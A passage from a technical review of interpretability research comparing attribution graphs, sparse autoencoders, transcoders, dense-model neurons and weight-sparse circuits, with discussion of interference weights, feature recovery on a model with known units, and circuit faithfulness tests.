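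The method also explains attention only partly. Attention depends on relative scores, so a head may attend to one token because its score for another is low, and the method has no automatic way to identify the important cases. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues showed that heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, and they changed the model's choice by moving that feature. They could not establish how the model determines which answer is correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) later proposed another approach, which splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable components.

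### Circuits for every prompt and interference weights

An edge in an attribution graph applies to only one prompt because it depends on a feature's activation and the frozen attention patterns for that prompt. Only the direct path through the residual stream has the same weight for every prompt. For a cross-layer transcoder, this "virtual weight" is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for the layers in between.

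A table of virtual weights is in principle a circuit diagram for all prompts, but interference weights fill it with misleading connections. For a feature that promotes names of games, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. A significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens, so these weights probably never affect the model's behaviour.

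One remedy is to look only at features that are active in a narrow domain. For two-digit addition, this gave a general circuit in which most edges made sense. Features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8", for example, both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5. A second remedy is to multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × average of a(s)a(t) / average of a(t)

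This removed many of the game feature's unrelated connections, but it also ranked some extremely small weights highly. It also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the product a(s)a(t) is always zero, so the diagram omits the connection even though the inhibition is complete.

Anthropic studied single prompts mainly to avoid interference weights, according to Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. The second and third limits that Gao and colleagues name are therefore largely the same problem. In the toy model, which represents 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights were similar across two training runs, but the interference weights were not. The problem was harder in a more realistic version, where the two kinds of weight overlapped in size and discarding the small ones was not enough to separate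 them.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, moved from toy models to a real but very small transformer, with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote it as direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. When the current token is "IN", the largest direct weight to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so that connection can only make predictions worse.

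They then removed the virtual weights with the least effect on the model's output. Removing 70 percent raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15 percent is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Nearly half of the virtual weights in a random sample reduced the loss on average. By a rougher estimate, 2.4 percent of the weights would preserve 90 percent of the total benefit, which is still about 8 million weights.

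Turner and colleagues conclude that reading global circuits requires identifying interference, but that this is not enough on its own. They suspect that better features would give a sparser description. The result may partly reflect their setup, since some of their transcoder features responded to several unrelated things. It still favours weight-sparse training on this point, because a weight-sparse model's few nonzero weights are already the connections between the units that people study.

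Global circuits also need features that recur from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Grouping features by hand solves this for one prompt, but different features in the group may be active on the next. This resembles the low reuse that Li and Subramani found for SAE features.

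### Features that switch on or off

An attribution graph normally includes only features that were active on the original prompt, but an intervention can activate others. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how much this matters, using pairs of SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Most of these SAEs keep only the k features with the highest scores.

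Suppose the cutoff is 1.00 and a feature scores 0.98, so its activation is zero. If an intervention raises the score to 1.03 without changing the cutoff, the activation jumps from 0 to 1.03, but the graph still predicts zero.

Such jumps were common. In the five public pairs that use this rule, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. On the main pair, from Pythia-70M, the graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Applying the cutoff again after the intervention reduced the error to 0.121. In a pair of SAEs with an ordinary ReLU, which has no jump, the standard graph's error was 0.075.

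The corrected graph nevertheless predicted the model's output less accurately. On subject-verb agreement, Li inserted each graph's predicted features into the model and compared the resulting change in the verbs' logits with the true change. The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the corrected one, which was worse than predicting no change (0.237). When one feature replaces another at the cutoff, the SAE's reconstruction changes a lot even if the model's activation hardly does. Normally an opposite change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess change, but the test held that error fixed.

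Much of the switching therefore seems to come from the SAE's cutoff rather than from a large change in the model's computation. The criticism applies most directly to claims about which features an intervention turns on or off. Anthropic's transcoders also have a jump at each feature's threshold, so they could have the same problem, but Li didn't test transcoders or SAEs with such thresholds.

### An incentive to skip steps

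Another criticism is that training rewards cross-layer transcoders for unfaithful circuits. Suppose a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas" in layer 5 and "Texas" into "Austin" in layer 9. A faithful transcoder would have a feature for each step. But a single layer 5 feature that responds to "Dallas" could write "Texas" to the output of layer 5 and "Austin" to the output of layer 9. Both versions reconstruct the outputs equally well, but the single-feature version leaves the Texas-to-Austin step out of the graph.

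The second version also has a lower sparsity penalty. If each decoder vector has length 1 and each feature has activation 1, the two separate features incur a total penalty of 2λ tanh(c). The combined feature has a decoder of length √2 and incurs a penalty of λ tanh(√2 c). This is about 71 percent of the total for the separate features when c is small, and it approaches half when c is large, because tanh can't exceed 1 however many layers a feature writes to. The shortcut may require a separate feature for every city, but only active features add to the penalty.

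In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of these interactions, and Ameisen and colleagues say it is unfaithful to the extent that the original model really works this way. Zhuo and colleagues found that layer 3 of their cross-layer transcoder used 13.8 features per token, although its output is easy to reconstruct, while the last layer used only 0.9. They attribute this to early features being able to write to later layers with little added penalty. But some of this sharing across layers may be legitimate, since a feature that the model merely carries forward needs only one node.

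Transcoder graphs don't always skip intermediate steps. The graph for the Dallas prompt includes the Texas step, and replacing the Texas features with California ones supports it, because the model's answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features and compared the results with the original model, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of the changes about equally well.

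The replacement score can't show whether a transcoder has skipped a real step, because the score tends to rise as paths get shorter, whether the missing steps were redundant or real. A better test is to block the suspected intermediate step in the original model while leaving the earlier features unchanged. If the model's answer changes and the graph doesn't include that step, the transcoder has skipped part of the computation.

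## Circuits in a dense model's own neurons

SAEs, transcoders and weight-sparse training are all motivated by the view that a dense model's neurons are poor units for circuits. Some of the evidence came from Marks and colleagues, who needed about 50,000 neurons to recover half of Gemma-2-2B's performance on subject-verb agreement. On the same task, Arora and colleagues recovered nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's performance with about 200 neurons. They defined a neuron differently and used a different method to estimate each neuron's importance.

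### Neurons before the output matrix

Marks and colleagues treated each coordinate of an MLP's output as a neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, each such coordinate is a weighted sum of 14,336 actual neurons, so it is unlikely to represent a single concept. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations, before the output matrix mixes them. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

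The experiment kept the four sentence structures of the original task and used 300 prompt pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many features as the model has residual channels. As in the earlier study, a circuit could include a whole SAE error term as a single node, which favours the SAEs.

With the attribution method of Marks and colleagues, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues replaced that method, which takes ten backward passes through the model, with one called RelP, which takes only one:

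score of v = (v₁ − v₂) × ∂m/∂v

Here v₁ and v₂ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and m is the right verb's logit minus the wrong verb's. The gradient comes from a simplified copy of the model that freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, as Anthropic's local replacement models do, and also freezes the nonlinear part of each neuron.

A Llama neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the residual channels, so multiplying each sum by its gradient counts the activation twice. Suppose the sums are 2 and 3 and the frozen factor is 1, so the activation is 6. The first sum contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and the second contributes 3 × 2 = 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both contributions so that they add up to 6, which keeps the total credit the same from one layer to the next.

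Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy only to rank the neurons, then tested each circuit in the original model by setting all other neurons to their average values. Averaged over the four sentence structures, about 200 neurons were almost perfectly sufficient, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. RelP improved circuits of MLP-output SAE features only slightly, so the neuron circuits became comparable to them. Further tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported this conclusion.

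Neurons also did well when the researchers left out the second prompt of each pair and measured every activation relative to zero. This matters outside grammar tests because for many behaviours nobody can write a matched second prompt.

If neurons give circuits as small as SAE features do, the reason to use SAEs must be something else, such as clearer labels. Using neurons requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. But Arora and colleagues compared neurons with only one collection of SAEs on one family of grammar tasks, and did not test cross-layer transcoders.

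### From Dallas to Austin in neurons

For a more complex example, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the question Anthropic's researchers had traced with transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They attributed the sum of the model's five largest logits to individual neurons and kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5 percent of that sum, except 12 they excluded by hand.

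This left 257 neurons. The researchers read automatically written descriptions of them, picked 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic's graph has the same groups, although it comes from a different model and uses different units.

They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of a set of 50 such questions, rescaling just one neuron from the "say a capital" group changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

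These interventions are good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step to reach Austin and that individual neurons take part in the steps, but weaker evidence that the 23 neurons form a readable circuit. The other 234 neurons also passed the threshold, and the group names don't fit every neuron well. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

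### Few neurons, many connections

A 200-neuron circuit in an 8-billion-parameter dense model seems at first to conflict with OpenAI's finding that dense circuits are 16 times larger than weight-sparse ones. The difference in search methods is unlikely to explain why the circuit is so small. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution, while OpenAI learned an on/off switch for every node, which found much smaller circuits than an attribution ranking did in OpenAI's own tests. A learned search might therefore shrink the 200-neuron circuit further, although it could also do so by exploiting ablations whose effects cancel out.

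The agreement circuit is small even though it covers a whole task. The 257 neurons in the Dallas example belong to a single prompt, but for agreement the researchers averaged the scores over 300 pairs to get one set of neurons for the task. However, the sentences follow fixed templates, and a circuit can keep a neuron at one position in the template while ablating it everywhere else, whereas OpenAI's switches apply at every position. A circuit for less regular sentences would probably need more neurons, because Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur from prompt to prompt.

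The studies seem to conflict mostly because they count different things. The agreement circuit includes only MLP neurons. The attention heads and residual stream keep working but don't count toward its size. OpenAI's circuits must include those parts too, and their size is measured in individual weights.

Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, because it has two input weights and one output weight for each of the 4,096 residual channels. Two hundred different neurons have about 2.5 million weights, while OpenAI's average weight-sparse circuits have a few thousand at most.

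Arora and colleagues also counted edges, but in a coarser unit, where each edge stands for the whole direct influence of one neuron on another, which can pass through the residual stream and the attention heads. They started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, with up to 500,000 possible edges between them, and needed about 100,000 edges to recover just over 80 percent of the performance. A better search might find fewer, but this circuit has few neurons and many connections. Weight sparsity removes connections, so the two results are compatible.

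The models also differ. Arora and colleagues studied neurons that multiply two sums together, a newer design that OpenAI's dense baseline, a small GPT-2-style model, doesn't use. They suggest that this design may let a model store more features without making its neurons less sparse. If so, their result may not carry over to OpenAI's dense Python models.

### How many neurons have one main job?

A circuit of 200 neurons is easier to read if each neuron has a clear meaning. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability startup Goodfire argued that most of them do. Cammarata had earlier helped establish the opposite view at OpenAI.

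The essay's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open dense model. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90 percent of the poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. A neuron whose two poles do unrelated things counts as two poles with one main job each, so the 90 percent figure doesn't apply to whole neurons.

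According to Cammarata, some neurons appear to mix unrelated things because they grow by branching. One neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the mixture arbitrary. The essay also reinterprets a famous neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as proof of arbitrary mixing, but Cammarata argues that it detects V-shapes.

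This approach is risky because a person who looks hard enough for a common theme can often find one, and a broad theme may also fit inputs that don't activate the neuron. A useful check is whether the theme predicts how the neuron responds to new inputs. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes the image neuron's theme as pointed objects and reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

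Cammarata says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated because they came just before the word "boat", and the labelling tool used only earlier text.

### From 1.7 percent to 70 percent

Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons interpretable. Cammarata now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reported.

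The two figures measure different things. In 2023, a language model wrote a description of each neuron, and the project scored how well that description predicted the neuron's activations. The 70 percent figure comes from judging, with much better AI tools, whether a neuron has one main meaning. Both figures are for the same model, and sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so neither a change of model nor sampling error explains the increase.

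A neuron that responds most strongly to ships and more weakly to many other things can pass the second test and fail the first, because "ships" describes its main meaning but predicts most of its activations poorly. The 2023 descriptions could also fail because the model that wrote them missed a pattern. Part of the increase probably reflects real progress in finding such patterns, but the two numbers don't show how much. Scoring the new descriptions of the 500 neurons with the 2023 test would show this.

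The Qwen3-32B figure is even less comparable, because it also comes from a different model and counts poles. In a survey of reactions to the essay, published on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz likewise warned against reading 1.7 and 90 percent as a like-for-like improvement.

### A main meaning is not a complete account

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the 2024 transcoder paper, accepts that people can understand some of what a neuron does. According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda thinks the difficulty is guaranteeing that nothing is missing. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could do something entirely different when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and that function could be part of a harmful plan. Nanda also thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic,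 according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

For circuits, this objection is about completeness. Labels based on strong activations give little information about weak ones, whose effects can add up. A hundred neurons that each contribute 0.1 to the same logit have as much effect as one that contributes 10.

Goodfire's follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measured how much the weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. On every token, the researchers ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the selected MLPs, and the prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

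They also wrote a description of each neuron they studied and tested whether another model could use it. Using the descriptions, the model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage they considered recoverable.

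This is good evidence that descriptions of strong activations capture much of what a neuron does, but it answers only part of Nanda's objection. A small rise in average loss can hide a large effect on a rare behaviour, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron that in rare cases has a separate function involving tornadoes.

The low share of neurons needed may also be unusual. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9 percent of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5 percent, compared with 7.8 percent of those in the chosen MLPs of Goodfire's model. The share fell with size in all four families of dense models, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.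 A task circuit can be much smaller because it only has to explain one choice, such as "is" or "are", rather than everything a large dense model does on one token.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to describe a neuron by what activates it, what it adds to the residual stream, or both. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at both. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron's automatic description, which comes from the same source as the labels in the Dallas circuit, doesn't mention John.

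Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a circuit can be large even when its neurons are readable.

Neurons can be useful without being fully explained, just as SAE features were for removing gender bias from a classifier. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

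## Testing sparse autoencoders and transcoders on a model whose units are known

SAE and transcoder features are hard to check in an ordinary dense model because its true units are unknown. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained a small language model whose MLP neurons can serve as the true units, then tested whether an SAE and a transcoder could find them. The transcoder came much closer than the SAE, but neither recovered the neurons accurately.

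### Eight neurons at a time

The model has five layers and a width of 256, and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but for each token it keeps only the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight vectors, one per active neuron, which is the form that SAEs and transcoders assume.

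The model is designed to have sparse activations, not sparse weights, so the experiment tests the tools people use on dense models rather than OpenAI's method of training weight-sparse models.

Because so few of its neurons can fire, the sparse model needs 8,192 neurons per layer to reach the same loss as a dense model with 1,024. When the sparse model was widened to 16,384 neurons per layer, 22.9 percent of them almost never fired, compared with 3.5 percent in the model that Korznikov and colleagues chose.

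### How readable the neurons are

The neurons are the MLP's real working parts by construction, but they don't necessarily each have one clear meaning. To measure this, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 neurons and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, describe each one from the texts that activated it most. The same model then used only the description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Ten did and ten didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

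| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 |

The sparse model scored 0.366 above chance and the dense model of equal loss scored 0.105 above chance, so the sparse model's lead is larger than it looks from the raw scores. Width alone explains little of the difference, since the dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 0.667.

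Many of the neurons have specific meanings. One fires on "lesson" when a character has learned one, and another fires on loud noises. A third fires on the colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "something strange:". It also fires on ordinary words such as "it" and "in", but only at about a tenth of its peak strength. The test draws its active examples in proportion to activation strength, so these weak activations hardly affect the score.

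A high automated interpretability score also can't establish that a unit is part of the model's computation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ordinary dense models while holding some of the SAEs' weights at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. The sparse model's neurons are certainly part of its computation, so the score only has to measure how readable they are.

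### Circuits for single prompts

The sparse model gives "eat" a probability of 98 percent after the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set, the circuit, that preserved it. Their score for sufficiency, which they call faithfulness, is the probability of "eat" with all neurons outside the circuit zero-ablated, divided by its probability in the full model. Their completeness score is the same ratio with the circuit's neurons ablated instead, so 0 is ideal.

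A circuit of 11 neurons had a faithfulness of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.20, so removing those neurons cut the probability of "eat" from 98 to about 19 percent. Removing 11 random neurons changed almost nothing. Some of the circuit's neurons respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", one represents hunger, and later ones promote "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

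Across 16 prompts, the median circuit needed 12 neurons to reach a faithfulness of 0.95. For one prompt, about wrapping a gift in shiny paper, 50 neurons were not enough. Completeness varied much more. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left the word with 90 percent of its original probability, evidently because other neurons could produce the same prediction.

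The circuits are small partly because so few neurons are active. If each of the ten words in the "eat" prompt is one token, at most 10 × 5 × 8 = 400 neuron activations are available. Each circuit also covers only one prompt, and its size excludes the attention heads, which remain active. Korznikov and colleagues give no circuit sizes for their dense models, so the median of 12 isn't evidence that activation sparsity makes circuits smaller. Each neuron has 512 read and write weights, so twelve have 6,144, at least as many as OpenAI's weight-sparse circuits have on average.

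### Matching learned features to true neurons

For their central test, Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on the MLP in the middle layer and an SAE on that MLP's output. Each had 8,192 features with eight active per token, the same as the real layer.

Every true neuron has a key, the input weights that determine when it fires, and a value, the output weights that determine what it adds to the residual stream. To score the recovery of the values, they found the learned vector closest in direction to each true one and averaged the results:

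score = average over neurons i of the largest cos(vᵢ, rⱼ) over all features j

Here vᵢ is a true vector and rⱼ is a learned one. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Suppose two neurons have values (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two learned features have output vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The first neuron's best match is the first feature, at 0.8. The second neuron's best match is also the first feature, at 0.6. The score is 0.7, even though the second feature is neither neuron's best match.

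The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE's decoder 0.465. Korznikov and colleagues then repeated the test with the wrong number of active features and with two other sparsity rules. BatchTopK shares out the active features across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka training makes smaller parts of the dictionary work on their own. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Setting | Transcoder, values | Transcoder, keys | SAE decoder, values |
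|---|---|---|---|
| 8 active, the true number | 0.709 | 0.564 | 0.464 |
| 4 active | 0.661 | 0.493 | 0.378 |
| 16 active | 0.720 | 0.593 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.564 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.422 | 0.365 |

The transcoder recovered the values at least 1.5 times as well as the SAE in every setting. Korznikov and colleagues argue that an SAE can reconstruct the output from merely convenient directions, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce what the layer does across many inputs.

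Another reason may be that the task suits the transcoder. A transcoder with the layer's own weights would have no error, because both use the same formula. An SAE with the correct decoder could still make mistakes, because it must work out from 256 numbers which eight of 8,192 overlapping vectors were added together. The alternative settings partly address this concern, since their rules for choosing active features differ from the layer's. But in all of them the transcoder still shares the layer's basic design, with one set of weights to read the input and one to write the output.

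### What a similarity of 0.709 leaves out

A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. If every neuron's best match had this cosine, each match would capture about half of the true vector's squared length (0.709² ≈ 0.50), compared with about 22 percent for the SAE's decoder.

The lowest realistic score is also above zero, because the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24 with any given vector, by a rough calculation. An average of 0.709 could therefore also mean that the transcoder recovered about 62 percent of the neurons perfectly and the rest no better than chance. In that case, most nodes in a circuit would be right but many would be missing, whereas if every neuron were partly recovered, every node would be somewhat wrong.

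The transcoder probably recovered some neurons much better than others, judging by experiments on artificial data. *Sanity Checks* tested SAEs on vectors generated from 3,200 known features, giving the SAEs the right dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, an SAE that kept the strongest 20 features on each input recovered 99.9 percent of the known features. When some were far rarer than others, as in real text, it recovered 43 percent, nearly all of them common ones. Three other kinds of SAE recovered 7 to 9 percent, although their reconstructions explained 71 percent of the variance. If the story model behaves similarly, the neurons that the transcoder missed are the ones that are rarely active.

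The keys were harder to recover than the values, with a score of 0.564. This matters for circuits because the direct link between two transcoder features depends on the first feature's output vector and the second's input vector. The score also matches keys and values separately, so a neuron can score well on both even if its best key and best value come from different features and no single feature reproduces the neuron's function.

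None of this was visible in the reconstruction error. The transcoder in the sparse model left about 1 percent of the output's variance unexplained, and the SAE left about 4 percent. A transcoder can therefore reproduce a layer's output almost perfectly with features that differ substantially from the layer's own units.

### Squeezing the sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to study how neurons come to have several meanings. They distilled the middle layer by training a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate its 8,192 sparse ones. The dense MLP failed to reproduce about 8 percent of the variance in the layer's output.

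To connect the two layers, they measured each dense neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 percent of this activity. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of a dense neuron's share. The two numbers are consistent because there are eight times as many sparse neurons as dense ones, and 20 × 8 = 160.

One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons with unrelated functions. Among other things, these promoted words for body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon". The dense neurons' weights also reflected the mixture, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60 to a weighted average of the associated sparse neurons' weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

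The figure of 150 probably overstates the mixing. Up to eight sparse neurons fire together, so a dense neuron that responds to one of them is also counted as responding to the others. Korznikov and colleagues found that sparse neurons that often fire together map to similar dense neurons. Either this overlap or real mixing would produce that result.

The result supports the superposition account by showing that compressing a sparse layer can produce neurons with several meanings. But these dense neurons had to imitate a wider layer. A dense model trained directly on text doesn't have to do this, so its neurons could be cleaner, as Cammarata argues they are.

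### From one small layer to ordinary dense models

Tests with known answers are most informative when a method fails them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that an SAE design that fails on artificial data built to fit its assumptions is unlikely to work on real language models. By this reasoning, the SAE's poor score in the story model is a serious warning, while the transcoder's better score is weaker evidence that transcoders work elsewhere.

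In an ordinary dense model, nobody knows how many features should be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that SAEs on artificial data learned the true features only when the number of active features was set correctly. Setting it too low did the most damage because the SAE then blended features that tend to occur together, and they conclude that most SAEs in use have too few active features. The same asymmetry appeared in the story model, where halving the number from eight to four lowered the transcoder's score from 0.709 to 0.661, while doubling it to 16 raised the score slightly.

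The right dictionary size is also unknown, and Korznikov and colleagues never varied it. Shabalin and Piotrowski varied it on a layer of Gemma 3 4B, a dense Google model. They counted a neuron as matched if some feature's output vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the neuron's. Of the layer's 10,240 neurons, 78 percent had a match with about 32,000 features and 93 percent with 256,000. Adding more features didn't help. A dictionary can therefore recover neurons in a dense model, at least when it is much larger than the layer.

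They also looked for features whose input and output vectors both match the same neuron. In most of the 13 public transcoders they examined, such features made up between a third and three fifths of the active features in the later half of the model, but a much smaller share of the dictionary. Retraining from a different random start usually produced the same neuron-matching features. Many of the other features changed, and they contributed little to reproducing how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

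The features that match no neuron are not necessarily all artefacts. With one training method, about 67,000 of 262,000 features recurred in a second run, but only about 13,000 matched neurons. Gemma had no neuron that responded only to "red", but a transcoder combined several neurons into features that did. In the story model, such a feature would count as a failure to recover the true units, but combining neurons this way might be the purpose of a transcoder in a dense model.

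Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran a distillation test on a real dense MLP from another layer of the same Gemma model. A copy with the same design and number of neurons recovered 72.6 percent of the original neurons. They counted a neuron as recovered if its input and output vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a neuron in the copy. A copy with an eighth as many neurons, the same compression ratio as in the story model, recovered 0.9 percent but still explained about 85 percent of the output's variance. Imitating the combined output without recovering the individual units can therefore also happen in larger models and with methods other than SAEs and transcoders.

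Larger models with known active units are feasible. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters, but studied interpretability only in a small one trained on TinyStories. In these models, a separate network picks a few neurons from a very large pool, so a standard transcoder could not simply copy the layer. Repeating the recovery test on such a model, with several dictionary sizes, would show how much of the transcoder's advantage over the SAE comes from having the same design as the layer.

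## Do pruned circuits show what a weight-sparse model computes?

The nodes of a circuit in a weight-sparse model are the model's own neurons and channels, so the circuit doesn't depend on whether an SAE or transcoder has found the true units. It can still misrepresent what the model computes, because pruning switches off nearly all of the model, and the few remaining nodes may reach the right answer by a computation that the whole model doesn't use. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't fully rule this out, and Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* gives clear examples in smaller models.

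### Mean ablation and causal scrubbing

A stricter standard is causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues set out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The method replaces activations with ones from other inputs, choosing replacements that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Gao and colleagues break it down into two requirements:

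- If two values of a node mean the same thing according to the explanation, swapping them must not affect performance.
- If a node is irrelevant according to the explanation, any value that it takes on pretraining text must work as well as its real one.

For example, one could scrub the string-closing circuit by replacing the value of the quote-type channel with its value from another prompt with a double quote, and replacing the values of all nodes outside the circuit with their values from unrelated Python code. The model should still close the string with a double quote.

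Mean ablation tests only a weak form of the second requirement, because it sets each node to only one value, its average. Suppose 10,000 nodes outside a circuit each raise or lower the right answer's lead by 0.01 nats, depending on the text. Their effects average to zero, so mean ablation removes their influence. If each node instead takes a value from a different random text, their combined effect varies with a standard deviation of 1 nat. A circuit that meets OpenAI's target loss of 0.15 under mean ablation would then have an average loss of about 0.21.

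In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the second requirement alone much harder to meet than mean ablation, and they say their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. They still defend mean ablation. Chan and colleagues had objected that it can push a model into states it never normally reaches, change measured performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model needs. Gao and colleagues reply that unnatural states should harm a circuit much more often than help it, so mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. They answer the objection about lost variation partly with their necessity test, which checks that ablating the circuit ruins performance. Circuits in a weight-sparse GPT-2 have failed this test.

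The reply would be more convincing if researchers chose the ablated nodes at random. Pruning searches for the combination of nodes with the lowest loss, so it favours the rare cases in which an unnatural state helps. The necessity test doesn't fully rule this out, because a node can be necessary in the full model but serve a different function in the circuit.

Gao and colleagues have a stronger case for preferring mean ablation to activation patching, because patching misses whatever the two prompts in a pair share, such as the variable's name in the set-or-string task.

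### Can two values replace each activation?

The first requirement of causal scrubbing concerns what a node's values mean. If a node only records whether something is present, two values should be enough, one for "off" and one for "on". Gao and colleagues tested this by putting a step function at every node of a circuit:

x → ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, otherwise r

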